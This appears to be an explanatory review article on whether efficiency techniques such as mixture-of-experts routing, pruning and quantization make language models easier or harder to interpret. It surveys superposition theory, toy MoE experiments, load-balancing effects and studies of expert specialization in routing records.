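# Do efficiency-driven sparse architectures make frontier models easier or harder to interpret?

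## The efficiency techniques and what it means to interpret a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block has an attention part that moves information between token positions and a feed-forward layer that processes each token separately. Training adjusts the model's weights, also called parameters, which number in the billions and exceed a trillion in the largest open models. Using every weight for every token takes a lot of computation and memory, so engineers run only some parts of the network for each token, delete weights, or store weights with fewer bits.

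Interpretability research instead aims to explain, in terms people can follow, how a network gets from its input to its output. Someone debugging a failure, or checking what a model has learned before releasing it, would like to point to a part and say what it does. The efficiency techniques change those parts. They may localize a computation, gathering it into a few parts that people can describe, or fragment it, scattering it over many parts and combinations of parts. Engineers adopted these techniques to save money and time, so there is no particular reason to expect either result.

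### What a dense feed-forward layer computes

Inside a transformer, each token has a running vector called the residual stream, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. Every attention and feed-forward layer adds an update to that vector. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this additive structure critical because it lets researchers split a final prediction into contributions from individual components. The split is approximate in practice because a normalization step just before the output is not linear.

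The feed-forward layer itself does two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them:

h = σ(Ax), y = Bh

Here x is the token's vector, A is a matrix that expands it to a longer vector, σ is a function applied to each entry separately (for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero), and B is a matrix that brings the result back to the original length. Each entry of h is a neuron. A neuron becomes active when x matches the pattern in its row of A, and it adds the direction in its column of B to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. Many recent models use a gated version, h = Swish(Gx) ⊙ (Ax), where the neurons are still the entries of h. G is a third matrix, Swish(z) is z times the logistic function of z, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

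A model is dense when it uses all its weights for every token. If the vector has 4,000 entries and the layer has 16,000 neurons, A and B together hold 128 million weights, and a dense layer multiplies by all of them whether the token is a comma or the name of an enzyme.

### Mixture-of-experts routing

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router that decides which of them run. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write the layer's output as a weighted sum over N experts:

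y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₙEₙ(x), with n = N

Each expert E is a small feed-forward network with its own neurons. To find the weights g, the router multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix R, which gives one score per expert, s = Rx. It keeps the k highest scores and sets the weights of all other experts to zero. A softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) turns scores into positive weights. Some models apply it only to the selected scores, and others apply it to all the scores. Suppose four experts score 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0 and k is 2. A softmax over the two highest scores gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The layer then runs only experts 1 and 2, and its output is 0.73 times the output of expert 1 plus 0.27 times the output of expert 2.

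Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the rest learn little. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*, review the usual remedies. One is to add random noise to the router's scores during training, so that it sometimes chooses other experts. Another is load balancing, which adds a penalty α(f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ), where f is the fraction of tokens an expert receives, P is the average probability the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is 1/128, or about 0.008, when tokens and probability are spread evenly across 128 experts, and 1 when a single expert gets all of both. Zhang, Song and colleagues warn that enforcing balance may degrade specialization. This also matters for interpretation, because the router then sends some tokens to an expert to even out the load rather than because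 of what the tokens have in common.

*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang et al., 2026) presents a family of open-weight models with both dense and MoE members, which makes the savings easy to see. The MoE member, 26B-A4B, has 25.2 billion parameters and uses about 3.8 billion of them per token. Each of its MoE layers selects 8 of 128 experts for each token and also runs one shared expert for every token. In Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, it scores 82.6 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, against 85.2 for the dense 31B model, and 77.1 against 80.0 on the programming test LiveCodeBench. The MoE model therefore scores less than three points lower on each test while using roughly an eighth as many weights per token. It saves little memory, though, because all the experts have to stay loaded in case the next token needs them.

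Routing sparsity, the share of experts active per token, is easy to confuse with the share of parameters active per token. A smaller share of experts means sparser routing. Gemma routes each token to 8 of 128 experts, about 6 percent, but uses about 15 percent of its parameters because attention, the shared expert and some other weights run for every token. Among the models that Herbst and colleagues study, routing sparsity ranges from 25 percent in Mixtral-8x7B down to about 6 percent in models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B.

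### Pruning, quantization and activation sparsity

Pruning permanently sets some of a trained model's weights to zero. A simple rule removes the weights closest to zero, while more careful rules estimate how much each removal would disturb the output. Engineers can prune single weights, which leaves zeros scattered through the matrices, or whole neurons and experts, which makes the matrices smaller. Scattered zeros save storage, but they speed up the arithmetic only on hardware and software that can skip them. Removing whole units speeds it up on any machine. A pruned network uses the same remaining weights for every token, whereas an MoE model keeps all its weights and uses different ones from token to token.

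Quantization keeps the weights but stores them less precisely. In the basic scheme, an engineer chooses a step size Δ, rounds each weight to the nearest whole number of steps, and multiplies that number by Δ when the model runs. The error in any weight within the range the steps cover is at most Δ/2. Four bits allow 16 levels, compared with 65,536 for sixteen bits. Going from sixteen bits to four shrinks storage for the 25.2 billion parameters of Gemma 4 26B-A4B from about 50 gigabytes to about 13, plus a little for the step sizes. Google offers quantized versions that run on consumer graphics cards, according to its launch post, *Gemma 4*. Some methods also quantize the activations, which speeds up the arithmetic.

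Quantization lowers the precision of a model's weights without deliberately removing connections. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2 and still links the same two units. A weight of 0.04 becomes zero, so very coarse rounding removes some weak connections as a side effect. There is no obvious reason for this to make a model's parts more distinct. The concern is that small errors throughout the network could blur distinctions researchers had found at full precision.

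Activation sparsity is the share of neurons whose output is zero or negligible for a given token. It leaves the weights unchanged. If σ turns negative numbers into zero, many entries of h are zero for any one token, and a program can skip the matching columns of B. It can also skip the matching rows of A if it can predict which neurons will be inactive. The Swish function almost never returns an exact zero, so engineers who use it have to pick a threshold below which they ignore a neuron. Activation sparsity resembles MoE routing on a finer scale, but the results have to be interpreted differently, because an inactive neuron in a dense layer has received the token and produced little or no output, while the neurons of an expert that did not run never received the token.

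### Units and tools of interpretation

The neuron is the obvious unit to start with because it has its own input pattern and output direction. Researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages where a neuron is most active, and look for what those passages have in common.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or a bracket still being open. Researchers usually assume that the model represents each feature as a direction in activation space, and they measure the feature's strength by how far the activation vector extends along that direction. This working assumption has been useful, but it may not hold for every property a model uses.

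Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles, but it has room for vastly more at nearly right angles, because two random directions there typically overlap by about 1/64 of their length. The interference stays small as long as few features are present at once. Toy experiments support the hope that sparser routing in MoE models reduces the need for superposition.

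One consequence is polysemanticity. A neuron is polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated concepts, and monosemantic when it responds to one. If features outnumber neurons and don't line up with individual neurons, most neurons respond to many features to some degree, and the passages that activate a neuron seem unrelated.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train after the main model to undo the packing. It takes an activation vector x and computes a long list of feature strengths, a = ReLU(Ux + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds x from a learned dictionary of directions, x̂ = Va + c. Training minimizes the rebuilding error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the number or total size of the active entries of a. Researchers hope that each entry will come to stand for one concept. Any part of x that the dictionary fails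 to rebuild remains unexplained.

Like an SAE, a transcoder uses a few active features from a large dictionary, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input. It therefore offers a readable substitute for the layer's computation, whereas an SAE describes what is present at one point in the model.

A circuit is a small set of connected parts that together carry out one behaviour. The standard example is induction, which can be explained by two kinds of attention head and the link between them. If a text contains "Dr Okafor" and later "Dr" again, one head marks each word with the word before it, and a later head uses those marks to find "Okafor" and copy it.

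Ablation is the usual way to test such explanations. The researcher sets a part's output to zero or to its average value and sees how the model's output changes. A large, specific change is evidence that the part mattered. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because other parts may have made up for the loss. After removing an expert, the researcher can let the router pick a replacement or leave the place empty, and the two experiments may give different results.

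### Five tests

People mean several things by "easier to interpret", and a technique can help with one and hurt another. The evidence in the later sections covers five tests.

One test of interpretability is whether each part of a model has a single meaning. Studies usually measure this by how well the activity of a single neuron, feature or expert predicts the presence of a concept. This test is the most popular and the easiest to automate, but it covers the least because it examines parts one at a time. A model made entirely of monosemantic neurons could still spread a single behaviour over ten thousand of them.

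The second test is therefore whether a few parts are enough to produce a behaviour. The researcher keeps some parts, ablates the rest, and looks for the smallest set with which the model still performs the task. The task is better localized in a model that needs fewer parts to perform it at the same accuracy. This comparison is fair only if the parts are of similar size, because one expert may contain thousands of neurons.

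The third test is whether a description predicts the effect of an intervention. Much automated work only checks whether a description predicts activity. One language model reads passages where a part is active and writes a label, and a second model uses the label to predict whether the part will be active on new passages. A good score shows that the label fits the part's activity, but the part may still have hardly any influence on the output. Herbst and colleagues give the example of an expert that closes brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language. If that label is right about what the expert does, ablating the expert should damage bracket-closing in LaTeX and leave French prose mostly intact.

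Existing interpretability tools may work less well on sparse or quantized models, because researchers developed SAEs, transcoders and circuit tracing mostly on dense models at full precision. A dictionary that fits a model before quantization may fit it worse afterwards. In an MoE layer, when two experts are nearly tied for the last place among the top k, a tiny change in the token's vector can swap one for the other, and the layer's output can jump. A transcoder computes a continuous function, so it can only approximate such a jump.

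The data, computation and labelling work that a method requires determine whether an audit can examine a whole model or only the parts someone chose to look at. Herbst and colleagues note that SAEs and transcoders need large datasets and a lot of computation for every layer. Treating experts as the units seems to take less work, since a model with 30 layers of 128 experts each has 3,840 experts to label, compared with perhaps millions of dictionary features. Training a separate dictionary for every expert would increase the work again.

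### Why the answer is not obvious

Take a single layer that chooses 8 experts from 128, as in Gemma 4. The number of different sets of eight is

128! / (8! × 120!) ≈ 1.43 × 10¹²,

or about 1.4 trillion. A text of a trillion tokens could not visit each set even once. Over thirty such layers the possible sequences of sets run to a number with 365 digits. If what the layer does depends on which eight experts run together, nobody will ever list the cases, and routing has fragmented the computation beyond repair.

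Yet each token uses only 8 of the layer's 128 experts, so someone who wants to know why the model produced a particular word can set aside the other 120 before examining any neurons. A dense layer of the same total size doesn't allow this, so in this respect routing looks like a large step toward localization.

Whether we need to describe 128 experts or 1.4 trillion combinations of them depends on how the experts' contributions combine. The layer's output is a weighted sum, and for a given token expert 5 computes the same E₅(x) whichever seven others run beside it. Only its weight can change. Within the layer, then, 128 good descriptions might be enough. But later layers receive the sum and are not linear, so they may treat expert 5's contribution differently depending on whether expert 40 or expert 90 has also contributed. Checking just the pairs would mean 8,128 cases per layer. A trained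 router may use only a tiny and orderly fraction of the 1.4 trillion possible combinations, but we can't tell from the arithmetic how orderly, and researchers who have looked still dispute what, if anything, individual experts specialize in.

### What is known about the leading models

Mixtures of experts (MoEs) now dominate among models with disclosed architectures. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) found that all of the top ten models with disclosed architectures in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's 2025 ranking were MoEs. Some MoEs now activate only a very small share of their weights. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion, about 3 percent, according to the blog of the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026).

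Google discloses more about its closed models than the other large American developers do. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Gemini 3 Pro as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer, a design that separates a model's total capacity from the computation needed for each token. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) states that Gemini 3 Flash is based on Gemini 3 Pro. Google then built Gemini 3.5 Flash on 3 Flash, and Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July 2026, on 3.5 Flash. The article *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* accordingly describes 3.5 Flash as a mixture of experts, and lists its parameter count and architectural details as undisclosed. Outsiders therefore know that these models route tokens to experts, but not how many experts there are or what fraction of them each token uses. The Gemini 3 documents also do not establish the design of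 the newer Gemini 4, which has its own model card.

OpenAI discloses less. The data and training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data filtering and reinforcement learning but not architecture. OpenAI's smaller open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, which Ye and colleagues use in their experiments, is an MoE, but that is weak evidence about its flagship. ApX, an independent catalogue of models, lists the architecture of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. Secondary accounts offer conflicting guesses that are not worth relying on. Zhang, Song and colleagues mention Claude 3.5 Sonnet in passing as an MoE model without giving a reference, while Digital Applied describes the Claude family as the exception to the trend toward MoE.

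Secrecy also limits what people outside these companies can study. Recording neurons, training dictionaries and ablating experts all require access to the weights, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models far smaller than the strongest ones. The six models that Ye and colleagues examine have between 7 and 106 billion total parameters, and DeepSeek V4-Pro is about fifteen times as large as the biggest of them. The models Herbst and colleagues use include OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token. A trend across such models may well continue at greater scale, particularly if it depends on routing sparsity, which can be the same in small and large models. But outsiders often cannot find out where the strongest closed models would fall on that trend.

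## Theory and toy models of how routing changes superposition

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained language model, so nobody can directly count how many share a dimension. Researchers have therefore studied superposition in toy models, tiny networks trained on artificial data. They choose the features in that data themselves, so they can check exactly how the network represents each one.

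### Why rare features share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network to compress n numbers into m, with m smaller than n, and then recover them. Each number stands for one feature. It is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a high S means that features are rare. The network computes

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

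Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the smaller space. Training minimizes the squared error between x and x′, weighting each feature's error by an importance the researchers set.

When every feature is present in nearly every input, the network represents each of the m most important features in its own dimension and does not represent the rest. As features become rarer, it stores more than m of them along overlapping directions.

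An example with two features in one dimension shows why. Let W = [1, −1], so the features point in opposite directions, and let b = 0. An input of (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives (0.8, −0.8), and ReLU removes the −0.8, so the network recovers the input exactly. An input of (0.8, 0.5) gives h = 0.3 and an output of (0.3, 0), which is badly wrong. But if each feature is present in 5 percent of inputs, independently of the other, both are present in only one input in 400. A network that used the dimension only for the first feature would miss the second in one input in 20.

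Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension a feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The numerator is about 1 if the network represents feature i and 0 if it does not. The denominator adds up how far all the features, including feature i, extend along Ŵᵢ. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, and each member of the opposite pair above scores 1/2.

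They also found that a small change in a feature's sparsity or importance could abruptly switch the best arrangement between ignoring the feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension. They call this a phase change. It gave them hope because it implies that some settings have no superposition.

In the same work, Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts (MoE) models would have less superposition than dense models. A dense layer runs every neuron for every token, so packing several rare features into one neuron saves a lot of computation. If a network computed only its active neurons, it could split a polysemantic neuron into one neuron per feature without extra computation. MoE layers skip some of the inactive neurons, since neurons for German can be in an expert that does not run on French text.

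### A toy mixture of experts

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested that prediction by replacing the single compressing network with several expert networks. Routing works as in a real MoE layer, but each selected expert has its own W and b and produces its own reconstruction of the entire input.

One comparison uses 20 features, a dense network with six dimensions, and an MoE with three two-dimensional experts, one of which runs per input. The dense network represents ten features and the MoE eight. Any two features can overlap in the dense network, but features held by different experts in the MoE never do, because those experts use separate weights and never run together. A table of all the overlaps, sorted by expert, is therefore block-diagonal, with three filled squares along the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The write-up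 is inconsistent about whether these models had a load-balancing penalty. According to one sentence, it was added to keep experts from falling out of use, but according to another, it was left out to isolate the effect of the architecture.

Suppose a dense layer holds nine features. Any two can interfere, which gives 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs. If three experts hold three features each, each expert has three pairs, for a total of nine. Someone checking what could disturb a given feature then has to examine two others instead of eight. This would make it easier to describe a network as a whole. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call interference a central issue in moving from explaining single examples to explaining a model's circuits in general.

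Counting pairs exaggerates the gain, however, because the remaining pairs overlap more. Three equally long directions in a two-dimensional expert overlap least when they point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, which gives each pair a squared overlap of 0.25. The nine pairs across three experts therefore total 2.25. Nine directions spread as well as possible over six dimensions also total 2.25, but over 36 pairs that average 0.0625 each. Each feature has a dimensionality of 2/3 in both cases. Splitting the layer thus concentrates the same total interference in fewer pairs. To reduce the total, the experts have to hold fewer features per dimension.

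Experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that MoEs have less superposition than dense networks, and that adding experts reduces it further. They trained networks on 100 equally important features. The dense network had 20 dimensions, and the MoEs divided the same total among 4, 10 or 20 experts. If a network represents a feature, the squared length of that feature's column in the weight matrix is near 1, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of represented features. Dividing that sum by the number of dimensions gives features per dimension. The dense network stored the most features per dimension, while the MoEs tended to store about one.

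The number of active experts, k, also rose in that comparison, from 1 to 2 to 5, so the trend with the total number of experts is less secure than the gap between the dense network and the four-expert MoE. The formula averages over experts by weighting each one by a number p and dividing by k. The paper describes p both as the probability that an expert runs and as its average router weight. The probabilities add up to k, so dividing by k gives a true average. Router weights add up to 1, so dividing them by k would understate crowding by a factor of two or five in the models with more active experts.

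The MoEs also had higher reconstruction error than a dense network of equal total size. The difference was about 0.03 to 0.08 across all levels of sparsity, although it narrowed as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the dense network's advantage to superposition, which lets it store more features. Routing itself probably contributes, because if an input contains features held by two different experts and only one expert runs, the output has to leave some out. The MoEs were at a disadvantage in this comparison because they used only four or five of their 20 dimensions for each input. Still, the paper's suggestion that interpretability may come without a loss of performance goes beyond these results.

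### Blurred boundaries and the effect of the starting point

Chaudhari and colleagues then looked for phase changes, using two or three features and experts with one or two dimensions. Networks with a single expert had the sharp boundaries that Elhage and colleagues found. With two or three experts, most boundaries became gradual transitions. When features were absent from roughly 48 to 70 percent of inputs, neighbouring settings in some experts led to ignored, shared or separate features in no clear order. This weakens the earlier grounds for hope, since there may be no clear threshold beyond which an MoE is free of superposition.

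Superposition was lower in these MoEs too, but the comparison matched models on active size rather than total size, so each added expert gave the MoE more dimensions. For example, two experts with one dimension each can represent two features that don't share a dimension.

The router's starting weights had a large effect on what each expert came to hold. In models with 20 features and four experts, Chaudhari and colleagues tried three starting points:

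- They gave each expert one feature. Each expert ended up representing that feature, and only that one, without overlap.
- They gave each expert five features in order of importance. The expert with the top five represented four of them cleanly, and the others represented none of theirs cleanly.
- They dealt out five features to each expert at random. Each expert cleanly represented only the most important one or few of its five.

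They also trained 100 larger models from ordinary random weights, with ten experts each. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 represented no feature cleanly. Those that represented exactly one feature cleanly each handled, on average, 9.6 percent of all inputs, 17.9 percent of inputs containing that feature, and 67.2 percent of inputs containing only that feature. What an expert represents is therefore related to what the router sends it, but only loosely. If language models behave similarly, two training runs on the same text could divide the work among experts quite differently.

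Chaudhari and colleagues describe their MoEs as more monosemantic, by which they mean less superposition, but less superposition does not guarantee readable neurons. Suppose two features point along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) in a layer with two neurons. The features do not interfere, because their directions are at right angles, yet both neurons respond to both features. The neurons in the toy model also have no special status, because its hidden layer has no nonlinear function. Rotating h and adjusting the weights to match would give the same outputs from different neurons. When Elhage and colleagues wanted to study neurons, they added a nonlinear function to the hidden layer and found that some neurons then represented single features while others still mixed several.

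### Why an expert might hold unrelated topics

A large enough MoE can avoid superposition entirely. Chaudhari and colleagues describe one with a separate expert for every possible set of active features. For 100 features with at most ten active at once, it needs about 17 trillion experts.

Actual MoE layers typically have between 8 and 128 experts, as Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) point out in *RouterInterp*, while text contains far more fine-grained topics and constructions. Some topics must therefore share an expert, and Lasy and colleagues argue that experts are more likely to combine unrelated topics. Sharing would do little harm to interpretation if the topics were closely related. For example, "medicine" would be a good description of an expert that handled anatomy, diseases and surgery.

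Lasy and colleagues start from a result in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, where features that often occur together tend to get directions at right angles and features that rarely do tend to share directions. Anatomy and diseases often come up together, so their features would often interfere inside one expert, but anatomy and tax law rarely do, so one expert could handle both with little confusion. An expert's weights could then show little interference even if its role, described from outside, was a list of unrelated topics. Lasy and colleagues use this distinction between weights and role to reconcile their view with the toy MoE, whose measurements cover the weights inside experts and not the router's decisions.

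The argument is plausible but incomplete, because related topics may also need some of the same computation, and an expert that handled them together would not have to duplicate it. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

*Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues, 2025) proves that experts can divide data by its underlying clusters. Each cluster has its own function to learn. The clusters also share a function, but its sign differs between clusters, so it cancels across the data. In an example the paper constructs, a single network never learns the shared function, but an MoE does. Some experts start slightly closer to one cluster's function, training enlarges the difference, and the router then learns to send that cluster's data to those experts.

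For C clusters, the proof requires at least on the order of C log C experts, so that every cluster has one that starts closest to it. If the unspecified constant were 1, 128 experts would be enough for about 35 clusters. The theorem therefore covers the case with more experts than clusters, while Lasy and colleagues are concerned with the case with more clusters than experts. Kawata and colleagues also train the experts and the router in separate phases, unlike ordinary training.

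### What a linear router can separate

The router cannot group topics in just any way, because it only multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, s = Rx. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, turn this into a proposition about any two token vectors x₁ and x₂:

‖Rx₁ − Rx₂‖ ≤ ‖RΠ‖ · ‖Π(x₁ − x₂)‖ + ‖R(I − Π)(x₁ − x₂)‖

Π keeps the directions in which token vectors vary most, and I − Π keeps the rest. ‖RΠ‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a difference between two token vectors along the main directions. If nearly all the variation lies in those directions, the last term is small, and two tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores. They will then usually go to the same experts, unless two experts are nearly tied for the last selected spot.

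Similar tokens get similar router scores, but tokens with similar scores need not be similar. A router that turns 4,000 numbers into 128 scores ignores at least 3,872 independent directions, so two very different tokens can get identical scores. Wang and colleagues find both patterns in five trained models. The proposition is therefore compatible with the mixed experts that Lasy and colleagues expect, in which similar tokens tend to stay together but unrelated ones may join them.

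### How load balancing can hide the topic

Lasy and colleagues also argue that load balancing can prevent experts from specializing by topic. A single text is mostly about one topic, so if training enforces balance within a small batch of only a few texts, the router has to spread each topic's tokens over all the experts, however similar the tokens are. No expert can then specialize in code, for example, because the router has to send tokens from a batch of code to every expert.

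Wang and colleagues' second proposition states this mathematically. They write each token vector as x = μ + ξ, where μ is what all tokens share and ξ is what distinguishes each token, with an average of zero. They train the router only to give each of the N experts an average probability of 1/N. For small scores, softmax is nearly linear, so the ξ parts cancel in the average and leave only Rμ, the part of the scores that comes from μ. If μ adds 0.3, 0 and −0.3 to the scores of three experts, their average probabilities are about 0.43, 0.33 and 0.23. The router can balance them only if μ adds the same amount to every score. An equal addition changes neither the softmax nor the choice of the top k, so the router ignores the shared direction.

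In a batch drawn from the whole training corpus, μ is whatever all text has in common, and ignoring it does little harm, but in a batch of legal documents μ also includes the fact that the text is about law. The proof assumes small scores and a router trained only for balance. Wang and colleagues expect the router to weaken shared directions rather than remove them in real training, where balance is a side condition.

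In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how the size of the batch used to compute the balancing penalty affects language models with up to 43 billion parameters. Common training software computes the penalty within each micro-batch, the handful of texts that one group of processors handles at a time. Models trained this way used their experts at similar rates for code, mathematics and literature. Computing the penalty over the entire global batch instead produced clear preferences, with many experts selected for more than 20 percent of mathematical tokens.

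The models also predicted text better. In the smallest model, trained on 120 billion tokens, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 8.167 to 8.038. To test whether the number of tokens or their variety mattered, Qiu and colleagues computed the penalty on small random samples from the global batch. Perplexity was almost as low, at 8.041, so the improvement came mostly from variety.

This supports the load-balancing argument. However, *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) notes that Qwen3 balances over the global batch, while DeepSeek-V3 adjusts a bias on each expert's score instead of relying on a penalty that feeds into the training gradient. Small-batch balancing therefore explains mixed experts better in older models than in these two. The shortage of experts and the interference argument apply to older and newer models alike.

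### From toy models to language models

The toy results don't settle which topics share an expert in a language model. The features in Chaudhari and colleagues' data occur independently, so the data contain no topics to group or split among experts. Kawata and colleagues' data do have clusters, but their proof assumes there are enough experts for every cluster. A language model has correlated features and too few experts for every topic to have its own, and neither paper covers that combination.

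Routing is also easier in the toy model because the router receives every feature as a separate number. A real router reads the residual stream, where features already overlap. Real experts then add their outputs back into that stream, so features from different experts could overlap again even if each expert kept its own features perfectly separate, and later layers would have to work with the mixture. The toy model cannot show this because it ends at the experts' output, which has a separate place for every feature.

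The toy experts also have a simpler task than a language model's experts, which have to compute something new from their input instead of copying it, across many layers with attention between them. Most of the toy experiments also run one expert at a time, whereas Gemma 4 selects eight. Chaudhari and colleagues explain specialization geometrically, with each expert handling a single cone-shaped region of the input space. That account may not hold when several experts run together.

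Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. Herbst and colleagues have since looked for the predicted effect by probing neurons in trained language models. This tests something slightly different, because the toy MoE yields no prediction about individual neurons.

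## What routing records show about expert specialization

Routing is the easiest part of an MoE model to observe. A researcher runs text through the model and logs, for every token and layer, which experts the router selected and sometimes what weights it gave them. Most studies then compare the counts for different kinds of text. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, define an expert's specialization in a domain as

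(tokens from the domain that the router sends to the expert) / (all tokens from the domain)

If a router ignored the domain and used all experts equally, each expert would receive k/N of the tokens from every domain, where k is the number of experts selected per token and N is the number in the layer. That share is 12.5 percent for OLMoE-1B-7B, which selects 8 of 64 experts in each layer. An expert that received 40 percent of legal tokens and about 12 percent of all others would count as partly specialized in law.

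### Three early studies

Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B selects 2 of 8 experts in each of its 32 layers. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) counted how often each expert was selected in the first, middle and last layers on parts of The Pile, a collection of text from many sources. To their surprise, the distributions were very similar for scientific papers from arXiv, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of computer-generated mathematics problems had a slightly different distribution. Syntax had a clearer effect. For example, indentation in code always went to the same experts, especially in the first and last layers.

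In the middle layer, consecutive tokens also had the same top-ranked expert more often than chance would predict, 24 to 28 percent of the time against 12.5 percent. In the first layer, the figure was only about 14 percent. Since neighbouring tokens are usually different words, routing in the middle layer probably also depends on something in the surrounding text.

In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made similar counts for their own model, which has 32 experts per MoE layer. The router spread tokens from code, books and other sources almost evenly across experts, and did the same with tokens from four programming languages. Routing differed more between natural languages. Tokens from both forms of written Chinese went more often to experts 5 and 16, while Japanese and Korean tokens went more often to expert 14.

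Xue and colleagues found the strongest pattern when they followed individual tokens. The ending "ed" and the token "an" each went to the same few experts regardless of the surrounding text, which the paper calls context-independent specialization. One expert's most frequent tokens included "can", "will" and "would", and another's included "have", "has" and "had". Token identity could explain the other preferences as well. Expert 21 received somewhat more code and mathematics than other experts, but it also received many equals signs and line breaks. Preferences for particular languages could also reflect token identity, because different languages mostly consist of different tokens.

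Muennighoff and colleagues found much clearer domain preferences in OLMoE. One expert in the first layer received nearly all tokens from arXiv papers, and code and arXiv papers often used the same experts in layer 7. General web text was spread far more evenly across experts. They also measured how often each token went to each expert. In layer 7, one expert received many religious words, another family terms, another place names and another units of measurement. The measurement expert was active on code and arXiv papers but not on books, and the family expert was among the three most active on books. Experts may therefore favor a kind of text largely because they favor its vocabulary. In later layers, routing depended more on the token the model was about to predict than on the one it had just read.

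Muennighoff and colleagues applied the formula they used on OLMoE to Mixtral and again found that Mixtral uses its experts nearly evenly across domains, so the choice of measure does not explain why the two models differ. Mixtral has far fewer experts than OLMoE and reportedly started as copies of a dense model, while OLMoE started from random weights. OpenMoE also started from random weights but still had little domain preference. One possible reason is that, as *Seeing but Not Thinking* notes, OpenMoE's training balanced the experts within micro-batches. OpenMoE also trained on only about 1.1 trillion tokens, compared with 5 trillion for OLMoE.

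Evidence from newer models is mixed. Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral test on a more recent MoE, using about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of The Pile, and again found little alignment between experts and text sources. They note that experts could still specialize in categories that cut across sources, such as kinds of syntax. *DBES* (2026), a benchmark for expert specialization, found large differences between model families. Qwen models stayed above 1.0 on its specialization score, while DeepSeek and GLM models stayed below 0.6. In all of them, specialization was close to zero in the earliest layers.

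### Two meanings of one word

If routing depended only on token identity, the word "bank" would go to the same experts in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, tested this with 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, with the same meaning in some pairs and different meanings in others. They asked each model to define the word in context and supplied the start of the answer, up to and including the word itself. For each pair, they counted how many experts the two runs shared at each layer.

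The models were DeepSeek-R1, which selects 8 of 256 experts and also runs a shared one, and two versions of Mixtral, which select 2 of 8. Two random selections of k experts from N have k²/N experts in common on average, so Olson and colleagues corrected for chance:

score = (observed overlap − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

For R1, chance overlap is 64/256, or 0.25 experts. A pair that shares five experts therefore scores (5 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25), or about 0.61.

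In all three models, pairs with the same sense shared more experts than pairs with different senses, and the gap was larger in the middle layers. The t statistic, which compares a difference with its uncertainty, was 12.1 for R1, 11.1 for Mixtral-8x22B and 7.8 for Mixtral-8x7B. Olson and colleagues report that the gap also grew with model size, but three models are too few to show that size was the cause. They acknowledge that R1 also has many more experts and was trained differently.

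The experiment shows that context affects routing, even in Mixtral, where the source of the text made little difference. It cannot show that routing follows word sense in particular, because two sentences about loans are likely to share more than the sense of "bank".

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran a smaller test of the same kind on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, using the word "apple" in everyday text and in code. The model routed both uses to mostly the same experts in the first layer, but the overlap was smaller in later layers. The researchers suspect that OpenMoE's context-independent routing came from insufficient training.

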